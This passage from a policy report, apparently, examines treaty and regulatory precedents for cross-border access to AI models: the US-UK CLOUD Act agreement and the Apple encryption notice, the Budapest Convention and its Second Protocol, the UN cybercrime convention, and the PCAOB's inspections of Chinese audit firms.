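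CSIS recommends varying the agreements more. The existing ones are nearly as broad as the statute allows, but others could cover only certain crimes or agencies, or require the requesting state to send the Justice Department a copy of each order. This would let the United States reach agreements with countries such as India and Brazil, whose legal systems differ more from its own. Limiting an agreement to named agencies would also suit safety institutes, since a host state could approve one well-run body without trusting the rest of a foreign government.

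### The notice to Apple

The agreement's hardest test came from a technical capability notice, which Britain issued under section 253 of its Investigatory Powers Act rather than under the agreement. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance, and can require it to remove encryption that it has applied. The authorities still need a separate warrant or order to obtain anyone's messages. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice, even to its own government, without the home secretary's permission.

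In January 2025 Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, gave Apple such a notice, according to Computer Weekly's *US says UK has agreed to drop encryption ‘backdoor’ demands against Apple*. The dispute was about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud. With the standard setting, Apple keeps the encryption keys in its data centres and can decrypt a customer's backups if it receives a valid order. With Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most data stay on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot decrypt that data. Press reports in February said that Britain wanted access to the encrypted data of users anywhere in the world.

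Two weeks later Apple withdrew the feature from Britain, though customers in other countries kept it. Jonathan Reynolds feared a similar response to compulsory testing of AI models.

American politicians of both parties objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said back-door access to Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation", and President Trump compared the order to something one would expect in China. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the attorney general to reconsider whether Britain was breaching the CLOUD Act, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. In March the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) demanded any copies the Justice Department held of recent British notices to American companies. Apple and Google told lawmakers they could not say whether they had received any. Ron Wyden proposed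 the *Global Trust in American Online Services Act*, which would change the statutory requirements for executive agreements.

American interests were divided, however. Salgado observes that if Apple had complied, the Justice Department would also have benefited from a law that Congress would probably never have passed.

On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that there had been an order. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), citing a timeline by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the second order as believed to apply only to Britain. Two senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing Britain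 to withdraw the order. If these reports are right, the American government objected more to the first order's reach beyond Britain than to Britain's power to issue such orders.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears such challenges, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The judgment of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) dealt mainly with secrecy. The government had argued that even confirming that Apple had received a notice would damage national security. The tribunal disagreed and confirmed that Apple had received one. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), the tribunal reasoned that the government had already departed from its own policy by letting Apple brief American officials and, the tribunal inferred,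 by authorising officials to brief the press.

The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether it is lawful. Apple argues that the act cannot be used to regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson said after the ruling that Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". As of 21 November, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

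### Why the agreement did not settle the dispute

Britain did not claim that the agreement gave it the power to issue the notice. The CLOUD Act provides that the terms of an agreement "shall not create any obligation that providers be capable of decrypting data", which at first sight seems to forbid the notice. In its 2024 report to Congress, however, the Justice Department took the position that the effect of a technical capability notice comes from British law alone. Padilla and Lofgren complained that the department's certification "splits the finest of hairs".

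Daskal (2025) argues in *The U.K.’s Decryption Order, the CLOUD Act, and Recommended Next Steps* that an order coupled with a decryption demand violates at least the spirit of the act. Salgado and Propp (2025) dispute the department's description of the act as "encryption neutral" in *Patching the U.K.’s Zero-Day Security Exploit*. They write that the act also forbids partners to use their orders to infringe free speech, and that nobody concludes from this that the United States is neutral about free speech.

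They may well be right about what Congress hoped for, but the comparison also exposes a weakness in their case. The rule on free speech limits what a foreign government may do with its orders, so Congress knew how to restrict a partner's conduct. Congress did not do so in the rule on decryption, which limits only the terms of the agreement.

The agreement still mattered to the dispute because, without it, American law would forbid Apple to give Britain a customer's messages even if Apple could read them. The agreement lifts that ban, so Britain could first use a notice to make data readable and then order the data directly from Apple. Daskal thinks Britain would presumably have made its demand even without the agreement, and that Apple would then have faced conflicting laws.

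The agreement's other safeguards did not help much either. A provider can object to an "Order", which the agreement defines as an instrument requiring the disclosure or production of data, and a technical capability notice requires neither. The ban on targeting Americans restricts which accounts Britain can target. Deedman and Propp cite this ban, along with Britain's duty to limit what it keeps about Americans, to answer American fears. But Salgado testified that weaker security leaves everyone's data more exposed to hackers and dishonest insiders, whomever Britain targets.

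Washington also had no assured way of finding out about individual notices, because the agreement requires each government to tell the other only about material changes in its law. Before the Justice Department's 2024 report, some providers had warned the department that Britain could use its powers to hold back security features they offered worldwide. The department recorded the warning but treated it as irrelevant to the statutory criteria. Apple received its notice about two months later. Article 12.2 keeps disputes away from any court, tribunal or third party, so no outside body could decide which government was reading the agreement correctly.

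### Article 12.3 as a brake

Salgado and Propp proposed using an existing clause in the agreement. Under Article 12.3, if the two states cannot resolve a dispute or a concern about how the agreement is working, either can bar the other from using it for "an identified category of Legal Process". The exclusion takes effect when the other state receives the notification, and the state that imposed it can lift it at any time. The United States could do this without the British consent, new certification and 90-day congressional review that an amendment would require.

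They suggested two ways of defining the category. The United States could exclude orders to any provider that had received a technical capability notice or one of two related British notices. This would be simple, but Britain could avoid the exclusion by moving the same power to another statute. Alternatively, the category could be defined by conduct, so that Britain could not use the agreement with any provider it was trying to force to disable or delay a security measure, give advance notice of one, or provide technical help with surveillance. The same wording could go into the Australian agreement and later ones.

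After such an exclusion, a notice would still bind the company under British law. But the American ban on disclosure would again apply to the orders in question, so Britain would gain much less from the notice.

The broader version of the exclusion might block far more than its purpose requires. British notices are typically meant for large providers that receive many warrants, and these providers presumably received most of the 20,142 requests. If a company were excluded merely because Britain required it to give technical help with surveillance, Britain could lose access to much of the data that led to the arrests and seizures it reported. That prospect gives the United States its leverage, but it is also a good reason to draft the exclusion narrowly. Threatening the exclusion might achieve as much as imposing it. When Gabbard announced the British withdrawal in August 2025, she credited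 months of talks and did not mention Article 12.3.

The clause formally gives both states the same power, but an exclusion would hurt Britain far more because it uses the agreement much more. A safety institute would be in a similar position to Britain's. A host state might be more willing to sign an access agreement if it could suspend one category of tests without ending the whole arrangement. But it could then exclude, say, all models above a certain level of cyber ability just as the institute was about to test one, and the institute could not appeal. Requiring the host state to give notice, or to let tests already under way finish, would make the clause less dangerous for the institute.

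### Testing a model and changing it

The agreement allowed Britain to ask Apple for data but not to make Apple change its product, for which Britain had to rely on its own law. Similarly, an agreement on access to AI models could let AISI test a model without letting Britain order the developer to change it, for example by removing its safeguards.

The line is less clear for models, because testers often want a version that does not refuse harmful requests, which requires the company to change something. But the company can make that change in a separate copy that only the testers use. The public would still get the model with its safeguards intact, whereas Apple's British customers lost a security feature. An access agreement could allow requests for special test versions while stating that it creates no duty to alter the version on sale.

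The CLOUD Act already had a provision of that kind for encryption, and it left Britain's domestic powers untouched. American negotiators who remember the Apple case may therefore ask for more, such as a promise that Britain will not use its own law to weaken the security of any model it is allowed to test. Britain could probably accept that, since AISI is more likely to want stronger safeguards than weaker ones. It would find it much harder to promise never to require changes, because Parliament might want to keep a dangerous model off the British market until the developer had fixed it.

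The negotiators would also have to agree on whom the company may tell. In a letter to the tribunal, quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote that Britain let Apple brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff about its case but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress. A host state is unlikely to let a foreign government decide which of the host's officials may learn what is happening to one of the host's companies.

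In his testimony, Salgado suggested that a foreign authority should notify the US government whenever it sends an order to an American provider, and that the government should have a short time to object in defined cases. He took the idea from the European Union, where the host country has ten days to review another member's order in some situations. For model testing, the ten days could run while the institute prepared its tests. A ten-day review would be shorter than the 17 days AISI went without access in September 2026, and everyone would know the deadline in advance.

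## The Budapest Convention and its Second Protocol

Britain and the United States took years to negotiate each of their two agreements, and each binds only them. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, gives many states a common set of rules. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the convention, but non-member states can also join. According to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, the convention came into force in 2004, the United States became the first non-member party in 2006, and 82 states are now parties.

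Each party to the Budapest Convention criminalizes a common list of acts, such as hacking and computer fraud, under its own law. It also gives its police and courts a common set of powers over computer data, subject to safeguards such as independent supervision, and uses those powers when another party asks for help. The powers cover any crime with electronic evidence, so police can use them in a murder case too.

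A state can't promise to freeze data for a foreign detective if its own police have no power to freeze it. Safety institutes would have the same problem. Britain's AISI cannot make a company show it a model, so it could not get the Korean institute access to a British model that the company refused to share. An agreement built like the Budapest Convention would therefore have to start with domestic law. The convention has been good at spreading the domestic laws it relies on, even among states that have not joined. By December 2025, the Council of Europe counted 134 states that had updated their criminal law in line with it, up from 70 in 2013.

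### Freezing data and ordering its production

Suppose the Manchester detective fears that a Californian provider will soon delete its login records. Under Article 29, Britain can ask the United States to have the records preserved. The provider must then keep them for at least 60 days, which gives Britain time to prepare a full request. Once Britain makes that request, the provider must keep the records until the United States decides on it. Because Britain does not see the records at the preservation stage, dual criminality is generally not required.

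A party can send the request through the contact points that Article 35 requires. Each party names an office that is open at all hours and can give technical advice, arrange preservation and help find suspects. If that office does not handle treaty requests itself, it must be able to coordinate quickly with the one that does.

Article 18 covers production orders, which require someone to hand over data. Each party must be able to order any person on its territory to produce specified data in that person's "possession or control", and any provider that offers services on its territory to produce subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and means of payment. In 2017 the Cybercrime Convention Committee, made up of the parties, issued guidance that the power over providers can apply to one with no office in the country, wherever it stores the data.

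A French prosecutor might therefore be able to order an American AI company to identify a paying customer in France, if a court accepted that a chatbot company counts as a service provider. The prosecutor could not use this power to get the model's weights, because they are not subscriber information. Weights probably count as "computer data", but the broader power to demand such data applies only to people on French territory, and a sales office in Paris is unlikely to control weights held in California.

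Articles 27 and 28 set rules on refusal and confidentiality for parties that have no mutual legal assistance treaty with each other. These largely match the US–UK treaty's rules on essential interests, conditional help and reasons for refusal. A state may also postpone help that would disrupt its own investigation, and can require the recipient to keep material confidential or use it only in the stated investigation.

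Default rules like these save much negotiation. A common text would spare the ten members of the institutes' network from negotiating 45 separate bilateral agreements. The practical saving is smaller because most of the models are American, so the nine pairs that include the United States matter most.

### Whose consent Article 32b requires

Article 32b is the convention's main exception to the rule that investigators must go through the other government. In *Trans-border access to stored computer data under Article 32* (2024), Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, calls it the convention's most important provision on access to data across borders. The article lets an investigator use a computer in their own country to obtain data stored in another party's territory, with the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person who has lawful authority to disclose it. If a blackmail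 victim in Manchester opens her own email account and shows the detective the threats, Britain doesn't need American permission, even though the messages are stored on a server in Virginia.

Russia has long objected to this article and has never joined the convention. It argues that the state where the data is stored should have to agree, because otherwise foreign investigators can collect data from its territory without its knowledge. Supporters reply that the parties agreed by joining. This answers the legal objection, since the *Lotus* judgment allows a state to act on another's territory where a treaty permits it. But investigators can still collect data without the host state's knowledge, because the article doesn't require them to tell it afterwards.

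Even the parties have disagreed about who can consent. In its 2014 guidance, the committee concluded that an email company is unlikely to be able to give valid consent to disclose a customer's messages, even though it has the technical ability to do so, because providers normally hold their users' data without owning or controlling it. A user's acceptance of general terms of service might not be enough either. The committee also warned that many parties would object if foreign police directly approached a person in their territory, and that some would treat it as a crime.

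A working group studied cross-border access to data from 2012 to 2014, but the parties did not agree to widen Article 32b. They later turned to a protocol that gives the host state a larger role.

### What the Second Protocol adds

The Second Additional Protocol, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in May 2022, lets an investigator send an order for subscriber information directly to a provider in another party's territory. The host state can ask to be notified when the order is sent, and can stop the disclosure on the same grounds it could use to refuse a treaty request. If the provider does not comply within 30 days, the investigator has to ask the host government to enforce the order.

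Under a separate procedure, the host government enforces the foreign order. It must make reasonable efforts to serve the order on the provider within 45 days, and must then require the provider to hand over subscriber information within 20 days or traffic data, such as records of who contacted whom, within 45. Once the paperwork is complete, the process should take at most 65 days for subscriber information and 90 for traffic data. That is much faster than the old ten-month average, but still too slow for most pre-release evaluations.

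Obtaining the contents of messages normally still requires a treaty request. In an emergency, however, one country's contact point can ask another's for immediate help in getting specified stored data from a provider, including contents, without first making a treaty request. The Protocol defines an emergency as a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". A kidnapping would qualify, and an attack on a hospital's computers might too if it endangered patients.

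The Protocol also makes joint investigation teams, which the amended US–UK treaty already allows, available to states that have no such treaty. The participating authorities agree on a team's purpose, members, duration and location, and on how they will gather evidence and keep it confidential.

The Second Protocol's data protection rules are unusually detailed for a treaty on criminal evidence. They limit how long authorities may keep personal data and generally require the sender's permission before the recipient passes it to a third country. A recipient that suffers a serious security breach must notify the sender. If a recipient violates the rules systematically or materially, the sender may suspend transfers, normally after reasonable notice and consultation. It may suspend them provisionally at once if the violation puts people at imminent risk of serious harm. The notice requirement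 would protect an institute from sudden loss of access better than Article 12.3 of the US–UK agreement, which lets a state exclude a category of orders as soon as it notifies the other.

None of these tools is available yet, because the Protocol is not in force. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, a page with news up to early October 2026, lists 52 signatories and four ratifications: Serbia and Japan in 2023, and Hungary and Costa Rica in 2026. The Protocol needs five ratifications and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. The programme of the Council of Europe's *Octopus Conference 2026* (2026) included a ceremony on 14 October for states to deposit further documents. Even if a fifth state ratified that day, the Protocol would not take effect until 1 February 2027. Britain and the United States signed in 2022, but neither is among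 the four that the page lists as having ratified.

Some states that have ratified the Second Protocol have limited how it applies to them. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* show that Japan has opted out of direct orders to providers. Hungary and Costa Rica accept them but require that their prosecutors receive a copy of every order. These limits weaken the Protocol but probably make it easier to join. Negotiators of a model-access agreement could allow similar limits, for example by letting a state accept joint testing but refuse direct requests to its companies.

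### The United Nations convention

The United Nations has adopted a broader rival treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia proposed and which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. The Dutch Treaty Database also lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as signatories. The United States has not signed. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

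Much of it follows the Budapest model, including the provisions on data preservation, a contact network and joint investigations. It has no counterpart to Article 32b, so it gives investigators no right to obtain data from abroad on a private person's consent alone.

Most of the controversy over the UN Convention against Cybercrime is about which crimes it covers. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each state sets its own sentences, and Human Rights Watch objected that some governments punish criticism, peaceful protest or same-sex relationships this severely. Technology companies complained about secret demands for data and weak protection for security researchers, who look for flaws by trying to break into systems. The weak protection for researchers matters for AI because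 safety testers do similar work.

Article 6 of the convention rules out interpreting it to permit the suppression of human rights, and a state may refuse help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. But these protections only work if the state receiving the request wants to use them, and a repressive government is unlikely to refuse another repressive government's request for evidence about a dissident.

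The first ratifications also show how much a broad membership can weaken a treaty. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the non-consensual sharing of intimate images. Vietnam declared that it would carry out the convention on the basis of separate cooperation agreements and reciprocity. All three states opted out of the clause sending unresolved disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

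States are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, with a meeting due in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to make it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI, and that Russia's longer list of proposals includes extremism and offences involving historical content. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they accept new offences. Governments also failed to agree in January 2026 on how far civil society groups may take part in the convention's meetings.

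### A trusted group or a wide one

To join the Budapest Convention, a state must show that its law meets the convention's requirements or soon will, and the existing parties must agree to invite it. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) reports signs that companies cooperate more readily with authorities from states that have joined, because those states must have certain safeguards. The Council of Europe is promoting its own treaty, but the reasoning is plausible. An AI developer would also have good reason to care which governments might see a report on how to defeat its models' safeguards.

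Still, the 82 states are not all close allies. Azerbaijan, for example, belongs to the Budapest Convention and was also one of the first three states to ratify the UN convention. An invitation to join shows that a state has suitable cybercrime laws, but it is little evidence that the state could keep a dangerous test result secret. A model-access agreement would therefore need its own entry conditions.

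The existing institutes' countries are not all in the Budapest group either. Six of the nine countries in their network are parties: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists South Korea and Kenya only as invited to join and does not list Singapore. The network's tenth member, the European Union, is an observer.

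A wide treaty would have the advantage of including China, the main source of frontier models besides the United States. However, neither the Budapest Convention nor the UN convention binds both countries. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention but has not signed the UN one, and China has signed the UN convention but has not joined the Budapest one.

For access to unreleased models, a small group looks much better than a large one. One careless or hostile member could leak a finding that harms all the others, and a host state would share less if it had to share with everyone. Leaving China out is a real drawback, though a smaller one for Chinese models whose weights are public. A wider group makes more sense for incident warnings, which reveal less and become more useful as more countries receive them.

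### Four provisions applied to models

Preservation, company consent, a contact network and joint teams could all support testing without moving a model's weights abroad. An institute would gain more from some of these than from others.

If an AI agent broke into a British firm's network, investigators would want to know what the agent had done and whether the same model would do it again. They would need the logs and the version of the model that was running that day, which the developer may replace within weeks. A preservation request could cover both the logs and the model. The model could stay in service, because preserving data means keeping a copy intact.

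The request would have to specify the model's weights, instructions, tools and output filters, because the same weights can behave differently when any of the others change, and the developer would have to keep them all to make the incident reproducible. American law already requires communications and cloud providers to preserve "records and other evidence" for 90 days at the government's request, with one 90-day extension. It is unclear whether those words cover a developer's own weights, so an access agreement should name them. The agreement should also apply when no crime is involved, since a serious malfunction may not be a crime. Preservation should have a time limit because the developer would bear some cost and have to guard an extra set of weights against theft, and the logs might contain strangers' conversations. The provision would otherwise place little burden on the host state,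 because no foreigner would get access until a later request succeeded.

Company consent suits AI models better than email, because a developer can authorize access to its own model, while an email provider usually can't consent on behalf of its users. If Article 32b applied to testing, AISI could query a model in California from London with the developer's agreement and without asking the US government. The article doesn't quite cover testing, because it applies to "stored computer data" and a test makes the model produce new outputs. It also exists to serve criminal investigations.

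Rewriting those words would be easy, but the host state could still ask a company to withhold its model, as the White House did in September 2026. A consent rule would therefore help an institute only if the host state also promised not to discourage or penalise a company that wanted to cooperate. Even then, consent has to be lawful, so a company could not use it to avoid export controls. The host would probably want the rule to cover queries and supervised white-box tests but not copies of the weights.

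A network of contact points would be the cheapest of these ideas to set up. Suppose testers in Seoul discover on a Saturday night that a newly released model will help users attack a common type of hospital equipment. The developer may not answer their call, or they may not want to describe their test to a foreign company. An on-call officer at CAISI could receive the details securely and find the right person to act. The Budapest Convention also allows a state to send another state useful information without being asked, and institutes could use the network to pass on warnings in the same way.

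Police contact points are useful because they can reach someone with legal powers. AISI has no legal powers over developers, so its contact point would need a link to a department that has them. Otherwise, the network would only share information faster. The agreement would also need its own definition of an emergency. The Protocol's test of imminent risk to life would exclude nearly all pre-release evaluations, but a much looser test would let an institute call every major release an emergency. A sensible rule might cover a specific, dangerous ability that testers have already observed, and leave routine access to the ordinary procedure.

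Joint teams come closest to what institutes already do, since several institutes have tested models together. A team agreement could let British, Korean and American testers work on the developer's servers under the host institute's supervision. It could set the dates, the model version to be tested and who may read the results. The British members could keep their most sensitive test questions from the developer, but perhaps not from their American colleagues, so AISI would have to decide which tests it was willing to run on those terms.

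Under the Protocol, states form each team by mutual agreement, so either can decline without having to give reasons. This is a serious gap for institutes, because if they had to form a new team for every model, the host state could block a test simply by not replying. A standing team with a fixed term of, say, two years would reduce that risk, because the governments would agree once, rather than before each release, on the kinds of model it could test.

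## American inspections of Chinese audit firms

Mutual legal assistance treaties, the CLOUD Act agreement and the Budapest Convention all serve criminal investigations. A safety institute's work is more like that of a regulator making routine checks without suspecting a particular offence. Audit regulators already make such checks in other countries, and China has been the hardest case so far. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade China kept it from inspecting firms there.

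### Inspection without a suspect

An auditor checks a company's accounts and tells investors whether they are free of material misstatement. It keeps the evidence for that opinion, such as bank confirmations and notes of interviews with managers, in its working papers. PCAOB inspectors don't need to suspect fraud to read the working papers for a sample of audits, question the staff who did them and judge whether the evidence was good enough.

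Hong Kong's audit regulator had an arrangement with the mainland that was closer to a treaty request. According to RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement*, the regulator signed a memorandum with the mainland side in 2019, received its first batch of working papers from China's finance ministry in December 2020, and completed two investigations with such papers in 2021. Requesting papers this way works when an investigator knows which documents to ask for. But an inspector often decides what to read next after seeing the first file. People who test AI models work in much the same way, because one odd answer can lead to a new set of tests.

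### Years of refusal

According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, rules China issued in 2009 required foreign regulators either to let Chinese authorities lead any on-site inspection or to rely on the Chinese authorities' results. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) adds that China cited national security. In 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the finance ministry, but it mainly covered exchanging information for enforcement cases and did not resolve the dispute over inspections.

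The three bodies tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm in 2016. The PCAOB could not finish it because the Chinese authorities withheld some working papers and redacted others, saying they might contain sensitive information or state secrets. Permission to inspect is likewise of little use to a safety institute if the host can withhold or redact the records its inspectors need.

In 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that China was obstructing its work. In a report quoted by Thomson Reuters, the PCAOB explained that China insisted on reviewing audit papers first and on allowing access only under a cooperative agreement. Other governments had similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities without giving up what American law required. China's sovereignty objection was therefore fairly ordinary, but unusually, no agreement with China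 had worked.

### The threat of delisting

Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the PCAOB determined for three consecutive years that a foreign government was preventing complete inspections, the act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in companies that used the affected auditors. The count began in 2021, so the first bans would have come in 2024. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, had shares trading in the United States.

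The act threatened to penalize companies such as Alibaba even though they could not make Beijing open their auditors' files. But the Chinese government wanted its companies to be able to raise money in New York, and it signed an agreement less than two years after the act passed. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the act "likely prompted" China to agree. PCAOB officials also credit the act. They have an obvious reason to thank Congress, but the timing supports their account.

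The threat also drove some companies away. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A government that uses access to its market as leverage has to expect that the companies that most want to avoid inspection, or least need the market, will leave.

### What the protocol provides

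The PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. The SEC has not published the text, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders know it mainly from the two governments' summaries.

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three main provisions. The PCAOB chooses the firms, audits and potential violations it examines "without consultation with, nor input from, Chinese authorities". Its staff can see complete working papers and keep information as needed. They can also interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

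The Chinese account was different. It described "thorough communications" to plan inspections. Chinese officials would obtain and transfer the papers and take part in the interviews, and the Americans would have to work from Hong Kong. The Congressional Research Service warned that these arrangements could let China influence the choice of firms or slow the work down. Employees might also speak less freely with a Chinese official in the room.

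The two sides compromised on sensitive material. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* quotes the SEC's explanation that the agreement allows no withholding or redaction "for any reason". However, inspectors would have "view only" access to restricted data, including information that identifies individuals, so they could read this data in full but not take it away.

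### The first inspections

The PCAOB chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities of its choice until after the signing. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results reports that the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022.

The inspectors deliberately picked the kinds of audit that China had previously blocked from inspection, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They started with five and added three as they learned more about the firms' work, including one after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They also set deadlines halfway through and at the end for the transfer of documents, to test whether China would hand them over. China met both. It had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection,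 the South China Morning Post reported.

On 15 December 2022 the board voted to withdraw its 2021 determinations. This reset the three-year clock, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). Later that month Congress shortened the period to two years, so any new obstruction would lead to a ban sooner. The board can also make a new determination without waiting for an annual review.

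The inspection reports came out in May 2023. Thomson Reuters reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, called the rates unacceptable but, according to CFO Dive, also said that such high rates were "not unexpected" in a first inspection. Eight audits, chosen partly for their risk, can't establish how common the problem was in China. But the two firms had a 40% market share among mainland and Hong Kong auditors of US-listed Chinese companies, so the findings mattered to many investors.

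### Access since 2022

The PCAOB planned to have inspected firms covering 99% of that market by the end of 2023. In November 2023, it announced settlements with three firms in China and Hong Kong. In *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, Williams traced the two cases against PwC firms directly to the 2022 inspections. CCH (2022) recorded that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had praised China's compliance "at least in 2022". In *Statement On PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*, Gensler (2023) confirmed that the access had continued for a second year.

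In July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). By then much of the inspection work had become routine. A batch of PCAOB inspection reports dated December 2025 covers firms in China and Hong Kong alongside others in Spain, Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands.

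Inspectors now also work on the mainland. In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, spent four days there, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side said that it would not lower its standards in China and that full access remained the key to cooperation. Washington was examining the agreement more closely at the time, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

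An American policy unrelated to audits could weaken the bargain. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to restrict market access for companies that the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies, as Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports. China opened its auditors' files to keep its companies on American exchanges, so it would have less reason to keep the files open if the United States removed many of those companies anyway.

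### The securities regulators' memorandum

In 2007, China's securities regulator joined a much wider arrangement, the multilateral memorandum on sharing information that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) has run since 2002. More than 120 regulators have signed it, including the SEC. Members help one another investigate offences such as insider trading and market manipulation by obtaining bank records, brokerage records and statements. The memorandum does not provide for routine inspections of auditors, so China's membership did not settle the PCAOB's dispute.

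Its screening of applicants is stricter than anything in the institutes' network. An applicant has to show, provision by provision, that its law lets it obtain the required records and share them abroad despite bank secrecy. Existing members review the answers, and an applicant whose powers fall short has to get its law changed before it can sign. AISI would fail a similar test today because it can't compel a developer to provide anything. Screening for model access would also need to examine each institute's computer security and staff vetting.

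The IOSCO memorandum requires members to keep requests and non-public material confidential. They may use what they receive for the purpose stated in the request and for related enforcement, but need the sender's consent for any other use. The memorandum is not legally binding, and a member can refuse a request on grounds of public or essential national interest. Cooperation depends largely on each regulator expecting to need the others' help later.

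### From working papers to models

The audit protocol is a closer precedent for model testing than any criminal request. The inspectors did not need to be investigating a crime. They chose what to examine, worked where the host allowed them to and left some material behind. Testers could work similarly in a supervised room. A view-only rule would protect weights better than it protects documents, because an inspector can remember a state secret but not billions of numbers. Testers could still remember a way around a model's safeguards, so they would also need confidentiality rules.

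Institutes could also copy how the PCAOB defined complete access and tested for it. For frontier AI, complete access might mean that the institute chooses which models to test, sees unedited outputs and logs, and can question the engineers. After each evaluation, AISI could state publicly whether the developer and the host government had met these conditions. The PCAOB's determinations had more force because they could lead to a trading ban, but even without a penalty, a public finding of obstruction would embarrass a government that claimed to be cooperating.

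This timetable would not suit pre-release evaluations of AI models. Inspectors read the papers of finished audits, so their nine weeks in Hong Kong did not delay any products. The act gave China up to three years to allow inspections, and developers would release several generations of models in that time. A threat meant to secure pre-release evaluations would have to apply to each model before it is sold.

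Leaks from AI inspections could also do more harm than leaks from audit inspections. Leaked working papers could embarrass a company or reveal a state secret, but stolen weights or a detailed report on a model's most harmful abilities could physically endanger people in many countries. A host government might therefore refuse access even at a high commercial cost, and sometimes it would be right to refuse.

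The biggest difference between the audit dispute and frontier AI is who controls the market. In the audit dispute, the United States was the requesting state, and it controlled the exchanges where Chinese companies wanted to list. With frontier models, the United States is usually the host, and a country like Britain or South Korea has much less to threaten it with. The European Union is better placed because it can restrict a model's sale in a large market. Where no such threat exists, Chinese companies have remained closed to American visitors. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) describes how technology firms declined to meet a delegation of advisers in July 2026. The advisers were not regulators, and the firms did not risk any company's listing by refusing to meet them.

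A British law modelled on the 2020 act would punish an American developer for a decision made in Washington, just as the act threatened Alibaba for a decision made in Beijing. This might work, because it would give the developer a strong reason to lobby its own government. But a British hospital or bank that lost an American model might find no other as good, whereas an American investor who could no longer buy Alibaba shares in New York had plenty of other shares to choose from.

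## The British institute's access to American models, 2024 to 2026

The British institute got access to American models because the companies agreed and Washington did not object, which was enough for about two years. Britain made no threat like the one the United States used to get its inspectors into Chinese audit files, which was to close American stock exchanges to Chinese companies.

### A memorandum between institutes

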